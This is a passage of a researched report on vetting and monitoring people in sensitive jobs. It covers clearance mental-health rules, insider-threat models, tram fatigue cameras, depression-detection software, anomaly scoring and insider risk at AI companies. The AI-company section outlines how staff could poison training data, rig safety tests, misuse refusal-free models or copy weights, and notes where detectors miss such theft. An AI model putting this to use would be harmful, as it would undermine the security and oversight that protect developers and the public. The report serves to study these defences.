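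None of these reports shows how many alerts end with someone losing a clearance, or why, though that information would matter most. The closest available figure comes from the director of the hearings office, who said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, but this includes many people who never set off an alert. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found "significant data reliability issues" in the official data on clearances, so the published numbers may be unreliable.

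Fast record checks do little against some kinds of insider. They find arrests and debts, but the divided loyalties behind most of the later spy cases that Schouten cites seldom show up in a credit report.

### What holders must disclose about mental health

Applicants used to have to declare any consultation with a health professional about an emotional or mental condition in the previous seven years, with exceptions for such things as grief counselling. The government narrowed the question in 2016, and the new wording reached the form the following year. Applicants now answer yes only if one of these applies:

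- a court or government agency has declared them mentally incompetent, or ordered them to see a mental health professional;
- they have been in hospital for a mental health condition;
- they have had a diagnosis of a psychotic, schizoaffective or delusional disorder, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, or borderline or antisocial personality disorder;
- they have a condition that substantially harms their judgement, reliability or trustworthiness.

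An analyst who sees a therapist for depression and takes sertraline normally does not have to declare it, while an airline pilot doing the same must stop flying. If the analyst answers yes to a mental-health question, the investigator may ask her clinician whether the condition could impair her judgement or reliability and, if so, about its nature and prognosis.

Adjudicators then apply Guideline I, on psychological conditions, one of 13 guidelines in force since 2017. The concerns it lists are violent, paranoid or suicidal behaviour, a stay in hospital, an expert's opinion that a condition may impair judgement, and failure to follow prescribed treatment. Adjudicators may not count counselling alone against anyone. The factors in the holder's favour are a condition that responds to treatment, sticking to that treatment, and a recent favourable opinion from a professional whom the government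 accepts. An officer who wants to keep his clearance therefore has a reason to stay in treatment.

The Defense Department's adjudicators made about 5.4 million decisions between 2012 and 2020. About 97,000 involved a psychological issue, and in 62 of those cases the adjudicators denied or revoked a clearance for that reason alone. That is about one in 1,600 of the cases involving a psychological issue, which is a fairer measure than the one officials tend to cite, about 0.001% of all decisions.

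That is strong evidence that people rarely lose a clearance because of a diagnosis alone, but the words "for that reason alone" exclude other relevant cases. If a depressed man also drank and fell into debt, his loss of clearance would fall under several guidelines, not just the one on mental health. Someone who gave up during a long suspension would not be counted. Officials could settle the matter by publishing how many of the 97,000 lost their clearance for any combination of reasons, and how long the others waited.

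### Do holders believe it?

The best surveys are of soldiers, many of whom hold clearances. *Combat Duty in Iraq and Afghanistan, Mental Health Problems, and Barriers to Care* (Hoge and colleagues, 2004) surveyed American troops anonymously. Half of those who screened positive for a mental disorder thought that seeking help would harm their career, twice the share among other respondents. Only 23 to 40% of those who screened positive had sought help. In a 2018 Defense Department survey, conducted after the form had changed, about a third of service members still thought that treatment would damage a career.

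Neither survey separates concern about the clearance from other concerns, and a sergeant may worry more about promotion or what the platoon will think. There seems to be no published study comparing how often clearance holders sought care before and after the new question, though the military health system has the treatment records to attempt one. Such a study would be worth doing because this is one of the few cases where a government, on a known date, reduced what people must disclose.

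Clearance holders could rationally disbelieve a percentage on a fact sheet. Few of them know anyone's full story, and they are likely to remember a colleague who disappeared from the secure area after a breakdown more vividly than a statistic.

### Insider-threat teams and the critical path

Record checks can't detect that a man is hearing voices in a hotel, so someone has to collect what people notice. In 2011, after Chelsea Manning, then a soldier, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up an insider-threat programme. Contractors had to do the same in 2016. A typical team includes security, personnel, legal and counterintelligence staff, and sometimes a psychologist. It can also use data from computer monitoring. A team with access to both The Experts and the Newport police might have put together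 the table above.

The government and employers still share information poorly. Contractors told NISPPAC in March 2026 that they had waited more than three years for a policy on sharing insider-threat information about their staff. Officials replied that the policy was nearly ready for signature.

Many teams organise what they learn with the critical-path model, which New Zealand's security service also uses. Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Laura Sellers set it out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), in the CIA's journal. The path runs from a predisposition, such as a psychiatric disorder or a history of breaking rules, through stressors and concerning behaviour to a bad response by the organisation. Managers may ignore the behaviour, investigate it poorly or sack the person without thinking about what he might do next. Alexis's case fits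 every stage, including the organisation's response, as his employer withdrew his access and restored it two days later.

The model was developed from studies of people who had already done harm, including American spies and ten computer staff who attacked their employers' systems. Shaw and Lynn Fischer had described those ten in an earlier study, *Ten Tales of Betrayal* (2005). Like the study of 49 sabotage cases, this research can't show how many harmless people fit the same pattern.

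Suppose that 40 of four million clearance holders will do serious harm and that all 40 fit the pattern. If 1% of the others also fit it, about one in 1,000 people who fit the pattern will be dangerous. If only 0.01% of the others fit it, about one in 11 will be. The ten accounts would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to tell which rate is right. Divorce, debt and quarrels with a boss are common, so 1% looks more realistic, at least for teams that count the early stages of the pattern.

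The insider-threat teams could supply the missing comparison group. Their closed files must include thousands of people who raised concern but never committed an offense. Researchers could match these people with the known offenders and see which signs, if any, distinguish the two groups.

Until somebody does that, the model is more useful for deciding how to treat a troubled employee than for deciding who is dangerous. An employer fully controls only the last stage, the organisation's response, and can improve it without predicting who is dangerous. In August 2013 Alexis needed to see a psychiatrist, and to stay off the base until he had. Both measures would have been right even if, like many people with such delusions, he had never hurt anybody.

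## Software that watches operators for fatigue, distress or theft

Continuous vetting finds only what courts, banks or the police have already recorded about a clearance holder. Other software monitors people while they work, for example by tracking a tram driver's eyelids with a camera, analysing a voice for signs of depression, or logging every file an engineer copies. Fatigue cameras have the best record in real workplaces, partly because closed eyes are much easier to detect than despair or an intention to steal.

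### A camera on the driver's eyes

On 9 November 2016 a tram in Croydon, south London, overturned on a sharp bend near Sandilands junction, killing seven people. It had entered the bend at 46 mph, well over the 13 mph limit, according to BBC News' *Croydon crash*. The driver had probably lost awareness of where he was, perhaps after falling asleep for a moment. According to RAIB's *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon*, the summary of the official accident investigation, nothing monitored his alertness or braked automatically when he went too fast. Trams have a control that the driver must keep pressing, but a drowsy driver may go on pressing it.

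In October 2017 London Trams fitted its fleet with Guardian, a device made by the Australian firm Seeing Machines. According to Transport for London, it has two infrared sensors on the dashboard, a camera facing the driver, another facing forward, and a vibrating unit under the seat. Software tracks small movements of the driver's eyes, face and head. (Researchers often measure drowsiness by the share of time the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils, which slow, sleepy blinks raise much more than ordinary blinks do.) When Guardian detects fatigue or distraction, it sounds an alarm and then shakes the seat. It also alerts the company operating the trams almost immediately through a data centre in Arizona, according to Stewart (2020), a letter for the British rail regulator, ORR.

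Guardian does not apply the brakes. The operator considered connecting it to them but dropped the idea in January 2018 on the manufacturer's advice. Guardian lacked the safety rating that braking systems need, and it couldn't always distinguish an inattentive driver from one rightly staring at a hazard. Sudden braking was already the largest cause of harm to Croydon's passengers, so a system that braked on false alarms could have injured more people than it saved.

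The operator's Guardian system recorded 382 fatigue events in the eleven months from April 2018 and 167 in the ten months from April 2019, a fall of about 52% per month. The cameras were running in both periods, so the comparison can't show the alarm's effect. The operator also introduced new work schedules between the two periods, based on Guardian's data about when and where drivers got tired. If those schedules caused the fall, the device was most useful for finding bad shifts. The operator also reported 52% less hazard braking caused by driver error, which is a closer measure of danger than fatigue events.

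Better evidence on the alarm comes from lorries. *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (Fitzharris, Liu, Stephens and Lenné, 2017) compared periods when a similar device warned the driver with periods when it recorded silently, which provided the baseline that Croydon lacks. Warnings cut fatigue events by about two-thirds, and by about 95% when the employer also got an immediate report. However, one of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, and the counts of fatigue events came from the device itself.

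The manufacturer, Seeing Machines, now claims in *Croydon Tramlink Advancing Safety, Wellbeing and Operational Excellence with Guardian* (2026) that fatigue-related incidents at Croydon have fallen by 86%, but it gives no dates or counts. It also reports that Guardian's data led to the discovery of sleep apnoea, diabetes and overactive thyroids in several drivers. If so, a device bought to prevent crashes also serves as a medical screening test, and the employer sees the results before a doctor does.

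### What the Croydon drivers objected to

The drivers' union Aslef complained that nobody had consulted its members about a camera aimed at their faces. According to the safety magazine SHP, about 20 members blamed the camera's infrared light for problems such as headaches, dry eyes and blurred vision. Transport for London replied that independent testers had certified the device. The union called two days of strikes.

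British Trams Online's *Tramlink drivers to strike* reports that Aslef also argued that Guardian would not have prevented the Sandilands crash, and that the union wanted a system that stops a speeding tram automatically. The first claim is uncertain, because an alarm might have woken the driver in time to brake if his eyes had closed. If he was awake but confused about where he was, the alarm might not have sounded.

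The union was right about automatic braking. London Trams later installed it at 13 high-risk places. If a tram passes a beacon there and exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h or 10%, whichever is greater, the system brakes fully. It works whether the driver is asleep, ill, distracted or trying to crash. Like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, it reduces the danger without anyone judging the operator's state of mind. Guardian is still useful on the rest of the network, where a drowsy driver could hit a pedestrian without speeding.

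LBC's *Train Safety Bosses Want To Put Spy Devices In Drivers' Cabs* quotes a main-line driver for Thameslink who said such a camera would be "an invasion of the little privacy that I have left". He said managers would see him singing, dancing and eating a sausage roll. He also pointed out that trains already had safety devices that the trams lacked, which weakens the case for a camera on a train.

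### American cab recorders

From 12 October 2027, the lead locomotive of every American commuter or intercity passenger train must have one camera facing the track and another facing the crew. The eCFR's *Locomotive image and audio recording devices* requires both cameras to record whenever the train is moving. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023), which sets out the rule, also requires memory that can survive a crash. It classes the recorders as safety devices, so crews who tamper with them commit an offence.

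These cameras are there to help investigators after an accident, and don't have to detect fatigue or warn anyone. In 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after its driver took a bend at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. With no pictures from the cab, investigators had to infer what had distracted him. The Federal Railroad Administration (2023) also expects recordings to help it find breaches of safety rules, so drivers have reason to regard the cameras as a check on their compliance.

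The rule exempts freight trains and doesn't require sound recording. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, criticised both omissions in the board's *FRA’s Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (2023). Audio would help investigators understand a crew's decisions but would also capture every private conversation in the cab.

### Inferring depression from a voice or a phone

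The largest recent study of detecting depression from voice recordings is *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression* (Mazur et al., 2025). Nearly 15,000 adults in the United States and Canada recorded at least 25 seconds of speech and filled in the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire used in the pilot survey after the Germanwings crash. The researchers trained a model on about 10,000 of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The model flagged 71% of the people who scored above the usual threshold for depression and cleared 74% of the others.

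If 5% of a railway's drivers were depressed, only about one in eight of those flagged would be depressed. Repeating the test would make this worse. A healthy driver has about a 26% chance of a false alarm on one shift, so if errors were independent between shifts, 95% of healthy drivers would have at least one within ten shifts. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on people whose ordinary voices the software classifies as flat, which would be little fairer.

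The study also scored the software against the questionnaire, so a perfect score would mean only that the software could reproduce the answers to nine questions that an employer could ask directly. The software's only possible advantage is with people who lie on the form, but the subjects were volunteers who would not lose a licence over their answers. People who hide an illness from an examiner may also be able to make themselves sound cheerful.

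High accuracy can also come from a flaw in the data. Many researchers test their software on DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews about psychological distress. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, found that models could do very well by using the interviewer's questions, particularly those about the person's past mental health. Such a model has learned how that interview goes when somebody is depressed, so it would be useless in a cab where nobody is asking questions.

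Models often perform worse when researchers test them on new people. *GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt nine published methods of detecting depression from sleep, movement and phone use. It tested them on data collected over two years from the phones and wearables of more than 500 users at two institutions. Across institutions and years, the methods did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in software that reads text. It studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half of them Black and half White. Models that predicted depression fairly well in White users did poorly in Black users, even when trained on Black users' posts.

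No published trial seems to have used such software to monitor working pilots or train drivers for depression and then had clinicians check the results. Results from students and volunteers are a particularly poor guide to how it would perform in these jobs, because pilots speak in clipped standard phrases over a noisy radio and drivers on night shifts sleep at odd hours whatever their mood.

### Looking for thieves in computer logs

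Software that looks for insider threats on a computer network usually starts by establishing what is normal for each employee from a few weeks or months of records, such as logins, files opened, emails sent and USB drives connected. It then compares each new day's activity with that person's past activity and often with that of colleagues in similar jobs.

The simplest score is the number of standard deviations from the employee's average:

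score = (today's count − usual count) / usual variation

If an engineer normally copies 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 70 copies is five standard deviations above average and scores 5. More elaborate models learn sequences of events and estimate the probability *p* of each new event given the ones before it. They score the event as −log *p*, so an event with a one-in-two chance scores 0.7 and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance scores 6.9. The software combines each day's scores and sends the highest combined scores to an analyst.

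A high score means only that the day was unusual. An engineer with a high score may be stealing designs or handing over a project before maternity leave. A spy who has copied the same few documents every Friday since he joined looks normal, because his thefts are part of the baseline.

Hardly any employers will publish their staff's records, so researchers mostly use data from CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT's best-known data sets simulate a company and add scripted crimes. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2017) used one with 4,000 employees and five insiders. The insiders' activity ranked, on average, above about 95.5% of all activity, but in a company of that size around 180 people would still rank higher on a typical day.

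Behavior varies more in real offices than in simulated ones. People change jobs, share passwords and work all night before a deadline, and a detector can mistake any of these changes for the start of a crime. It can also learn patterns specific to CERT's scripted scenarios and miss a thief who acts differently. In another popular CERT dataset, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious, a far higher rate than an ordinary company would have.

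*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) uses two datasets of real activity alongside CERT's, but neither includes a long-serving employee who decided to betray a real employer. One comes from a competition with 24 participants. The other consists of login records that Los Alamos National Laboratory released in 2015 with names removed, and the intruders in it were security staff playing attackers.

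Language models can help connect different kinds of evidence. A conventional detector detects that an engineer downloaded 70 files, while a language model can also process the email in which she arranges the handover. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested the idea on artificial system logs written by Claude Sonnet 3.7, in which 1% of the messages pointed to an insider. It compared how well Claude and GPT-4o found those messages. Claude raised fewer false alarms, but it had also written the logs, which may have given it an advantage.

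*OrgForge-IT* (2026) avoids part of this problem. A conventional program decides what happens in a simulated company, and language models only write the emails and other text, so the researchers know exactly who did what. About 100 of the 2,904 records (3.6%) matter. The ten models tested were about equally good at picking out records that deserved a closer look. They split into a better and a worse group on the harder task of reaching a verdict about a person, where a mistake can lead to someone losing their job.

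A language model can also write a plausible account of why it suspects an employee, which an investigator may find more convincing than a score alone. *How Reliable Are Explanations* warns that a small choice in analysing such a model, made by someone who already knows the outcome, can erase or reverse a conclusion. An investigator should therefore check the files and emails the explanation cites, because the explanation is not evidence of what the employee did.

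### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its rationale is that the science is weak and that employees are in a poor position to refuse. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which covers faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text.

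The Commission reads the exception narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer may not use emotion recognition to catch thieves. Medical uses that count as therapy need a certified medical device. Any use must be strictly necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose, and the employer can't reuse the data for anything else. Employers may not monitor stress in general, but the Commission would let them measure stress or boredom where it creates a specific danger, for instance to someone operating dangerous machines.

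If a tram company in Brussels installed a fatigue camera like the one in Croydon, which is outside the EU, the ban would not apply and the company would need no exception. The camera would analyse biometric data at work, but under the Act fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also give a camera that detects a drowsy or suddenly ill driver as an example of a system that is not high-risk emotion recognition.

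The company could lose that advantage by using the camera for other purposes, such as ranking drivers by their alerts to decide on promotions. The system would then be evaluating workers, which is another reason for it to count as high-risk. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that tools that score behaviour can't use the Act's exemption for lower-risk systems. The GDPR applies in either case.

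If the company added software that looks for depression in the driver's face and voice, that software would very likely be unlawful. Depression is an illness, and the Commission says that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, but it also gives a system for detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of what remains banned. The danger of a tram might justify a device that detects acute panic at the controls. But depression lasts for weeks, and a confidential questionnaire at the driver's medical is less intrusive and probably at least as accurate.

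Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding, so a court could still disagree. If the court accepted that the software infers only health, the ban would not apply, but the software would probably be high-risk under the draft guidelines because it sorts people by health using biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points to other gaps, such as the unclear line between moods and emotions. The ban also mentions emotions but not intentions, so it is unclear whether it covers software that looks for suicidal intent. A year after the Act's bans took effect, no regulator had announced any action under them, according to another article in the series, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

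Because the ban covers only biometric data, it stops an employer from using a camera to infer from an engineer's frown that he is angry, but not from using a language model to infer the same thing from his emails. Data protection law still restricts reading staff emails, but an engineer who fears being judged unstable has little reason to care which kind of data the software used.

### What happens to trust

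Monitoring at work tends to have small, mostly unfavorable effects on average. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled the research and found that monitored employees were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, broke rules slightly more often, and performed no better. In one experiment in *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner, Bush and colleagues, 2021), people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. Most of this research concerns ordinary jobs, where monitoring protects the employer's money, so drivers may feel differently about an alarm that could save their lives.

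Croydon's experience suggests that drivers' acceptance can recover. Seeing Machines, which sells Guardian, concedes that the rushed introduction after the crash caused problems and that the operator had to rebuild acceptance. The company says drivers now see the device as support for their wellbeing, but it gives no survey results. The published figures also don't show whether drivers became more or less willing to say they were too tired to work. This matters because a driver who reports sick before a shift is safer than one whom the seat shakes awake during it. After Sandilands, RAIB also recommended encouraging staff to report their own mistakes. Croydon's operator could compare how many drivers reported their own fatigue before and after October 2017.

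The case for a camera is strongest where nobody else can watch the operator. Colleagues may notice that a nuclear plant worker is slurring his words, but a tram driver is alone in the cab and may fall asleep for a moment without remembering it. Even a driver who trusts his supervisor cannot report a lapse he doesn't remember. An office worker's manager can ask how things are going, and will probably learn more from the answer than from a score based on typing.

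The harm that monitoring does to a driver depends on who receives the data. An alarm that sounds only in the cab does her almost no harm, but the lorry study suggests that it is also less effective than one that alerts the employer. As a compromise, a supervisor would be told immediately when a driver is too tired to continue, planners would see only anonymous totals for each route and shift, and signs of possible illness would go to an occupational doctor. The supervisor could then take a sleepy driver off the tram without learning that she has sleep apnoea.

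## Staff of AI companies who can reach models and training systems

An engineer at a company that builds the most capable AI models may have access to model weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and fit on a portable hard drive. Each AI company largely decides for itself how to check its staff, whereas the US government certifies the people who handle its nuclear warheads.

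### What a trusted employee could do

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief could also retrain the model to remove its safety measures.

An employee can do serious harm without stealing anything. Someone with access to training could poison the next model's data or rig its safety tests. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the usual refusals, to test what they can do. An employee could ask such a version for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The danger may be greatest before the public knows a model exists. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities,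 for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

Two companies have described tampering by their own people, though neither account has been tested in a criminal court. In 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, saying he had maliciously interfered with the training of a model, and later sued him. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It promised that employees would no longer be able to change the instructions without review.

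### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The best-documented insider case at an AI company concerns chips and data centres. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. Prosecutors said he pasted the material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those.

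By 2023 Ding was running an AI start-up in China while still on Google's payroll. Prosecutors said an intern scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though Ding was at work when he was in China. The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) reports that the scheme fell apart in late 2023, when Google learned he had publicly pitched the start-up to investors.

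A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no evidence at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison for the thefts, because he thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient. Ding is appealing, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

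So far, the courts have established theft for a private business, not spying for a state. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the start-up didn't exist yet. Software that looks for unusual copying might also have missed the theft. According to a 2025 indictment, Ding copied more than 1,000 files over about a year, or roughly four per working day if he spread them evenly. For an engineer whose copying normally varies by ten files a day, four extra files add only 0.4 to the simple score described in the section on monitoring software. A regular search of Chinese company records for the names of staff with sensitive access might have worked better, since Ding had not told Google about either of the Chinese companies he was involved with.

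His lawyer argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of employees could open them. The jury rejected that defence, but the breadth of access is still a fair criticism of how Google protected the files.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Security cameras had recorded him on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to use. He has not been convicted, and a court has ordered him held in custody.

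Prosecutors allege that he exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project there. They say he agreed but wanted to wait until his shares vested. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, he earned $385,000 a year and had received a $2.2 million equity grant, so a credit check would probably not have raised concern. Prosecutors also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build the recorder, which any monitoring of his own account would have missed.

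If the allegations are true, he was after executives' conversations, so the protections around OpenAI's model weights were irrelevant. OpenAI found the device about two days after somebody installed it and used camera footage to identify a suspect.

### What the companies say they do

AI companies have started to hire former counterintelligence staff. OpenAI made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security in August 2025, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. OpenAI also separates parts of its offices with turnstiles, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where the Superintelligence Lab works. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays these details from the Financial Times.

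Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, limits their access and monitors insider risk. It wrote in its stock exchange filing that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it, and that states or competitors might pressure staff after they join. Google limits where badges work and has engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms without outside phones or computers, according to Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*.

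When Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard called ASL-3 in May 2025, it said that access to model weights now required a second person's approval. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, this gives security staff time to notice if someone is copying them. At one megabyte a second, for example, a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to copy out. The limit doesn't protect know-how, because two thousand pages of PDFs like Ding's would get through at the same rate in a few minutes.

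Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed people speaking to journalists. OpenAI and Anthropic do hold ISO 27001 certificates, which require outside auditors to check that a company manages information security systematically. These audits cover access rights and the screening of recruits, but the auditors don't simulate an insider's attempt to steal a model.

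The most informative statement comes from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues. It excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 is meant to stop, because defending against them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

### What regulators might learn

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to protect against insider threats, but signing is voluntary.

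Delaney and colleagues propose what developers should tell regulators about insiders. They group the evidence under the detective's headings of means, motive and opportunity:

| | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Means | How much more an insider could do with the internal model than with public ones, and whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Background checks for high-risk roles, breaches of security rules, how the company handles worrying behaviour, and how many people it flagged |
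| Opportunity | How many people can query the model, retrain it or copy its weights, what the company logs, which actions need several people's approval, and the results of simulated insider attacks |

The developer would send this every three months in a confidential annex, since publishing the defences would help someone get round them. It would also send an update within 14 days if a serious security breach or other event undermined its argument that internal use is safe.

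The evidence on motive is the weakest part. Delaney and colleagues count a low number of flagged employees in a company's favour if its vetting is thorough and its deterrents are strong. But a company that never looks will flag nobody, and one that expects a regulator to read the number has a reason to flag fewer people. The simulated attacks are much better evidence. If the company asks a trusted engineer to try to take the weights and three colleagues stop her, the regulator learns that staff can stop an insider, which a count of flagged employees can't show.

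Regulators may not hear about every theft either. SB 53 generally requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts only if it has led to death or injury. By then the weights could have been in a foreign data centre for a year. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has until early February 2027 to make recommendations, is considering mandatory reporting by developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's head has talked mainly about harm done by AI systems, not by staff.

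### RAND's security levels

The think tank RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should hold against criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 against routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 against those hackers' highest-priority operations. RAND thought that level 5 was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from governments. It also recommended cheaper measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people near them and setting up insider-threat programmes.

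No law requires these proposed levels, but companies have begun to use them. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND level for models that reach particular danger thresholds. Anthropic's ASL-3 has a similar name to RAND's level 3 but is a separate standard, and it does not cover some of the insiders whom level 3 is supposed to stop. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service is even harder to stop, because she has both an insider's access and a state's resources. No company appears to have shown publicly that it could stop such an engineer.

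### Should AI engineers be certified like warhead technicians?

The best argument for nuclear-style certification, with its yearly security review and psychologist's interview, is that some AI staff can do enough harm to justify treating them like warhead technicians. Stolen weights are also harder to recover than a stolen warhead component because a thief can copy them. Repeated checks suit a danger that develops after hiring, as it did with Ding. Certification could be limited to the few people who can copy weights or change training without anyone's approval.

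The yearly psychological assessment is the hardest part to defend. The dangers at an AI company are mostly betrayal and sabotage, and no public evidence suggests that Ding was mentally ill. Some pilots put off treatment for depression because they fear being grounded, and an engineer who expects to lose her access might do the same. The Americans with Disabilities Act also limits when employers can require medical examinations. Nuclear plants can point to a federal rule that requires psychological assessments, but AI companies have no such rule.

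Nationality is a bigger problem for the companies. American security clearances are normally open only to citizens. In 2022, according to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Copying the clearance rules would therefore exclude a large part of the workforce, and some would join competitors abroad. A company that did this might also break the law, which forbids most employers to reject refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

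The cases of Ding and Alfozan are weak evidence about thousands of foreign engineers, although supporters of stricter rules will point out that both are foreign nationals. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that vetting based on risk would let American companies keep recruiting abroad. That could mean basing checks on what people can access and whom they answer to outside work, rather than on their citizenship.

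The parts of the nuclear system most worth copying don't require judging anyone's character. If copying weights or changing a training run takes two people, a lone thief or saboteur has to deceive or recruit a colleague. A short access list, renewed every month as at nuclear plants, also leaves fewer people worth bribing. These measures slow research, but they don't require psychological assessments or exclude people born abroad.

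### When the insider is a whistleblower

An employee who believes that her company is about to release a dangerous model may look much like an insider threat. She is angry with management, reads documents outside her project, saves copies and talks to outsiders. Most of this would count as warning signs under the critical-path model. If a certifier asked about her attitude to the work, as commanders in the nuclear forces do, she would express doubts.

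In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He says he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about the company's weak defences against foreign spies. OpenAI says his concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a private certification scheme would produce more disputes like this, in which the employer judges its own critics.

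California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American protection written for AI staff. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

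SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors or protect anyone who goes to the press. An engineer who stumbles on a problem in the training code has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect more people nationwide but had apparently not become law by late 2026. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

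Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity would not have covered Ding, who took files for his start-up, but it does cover an engineer who confidentially gives the attorney general evidence of a crime. Monitoring software can't distinguish the two cases while the files are being copied.

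A company can limit the damage by keeping the people who receive safety concerns separate from those who investigate insiders, so that raising a concern doesn't start an investigation of the person who raised it. It also needs a way for staff to contest losing access. An engineer who loses access soon after criticising her employer has at least as good a claim to an independent hearing as a contractor's employee who loses a clearance.

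## AI agents with the access of an employee

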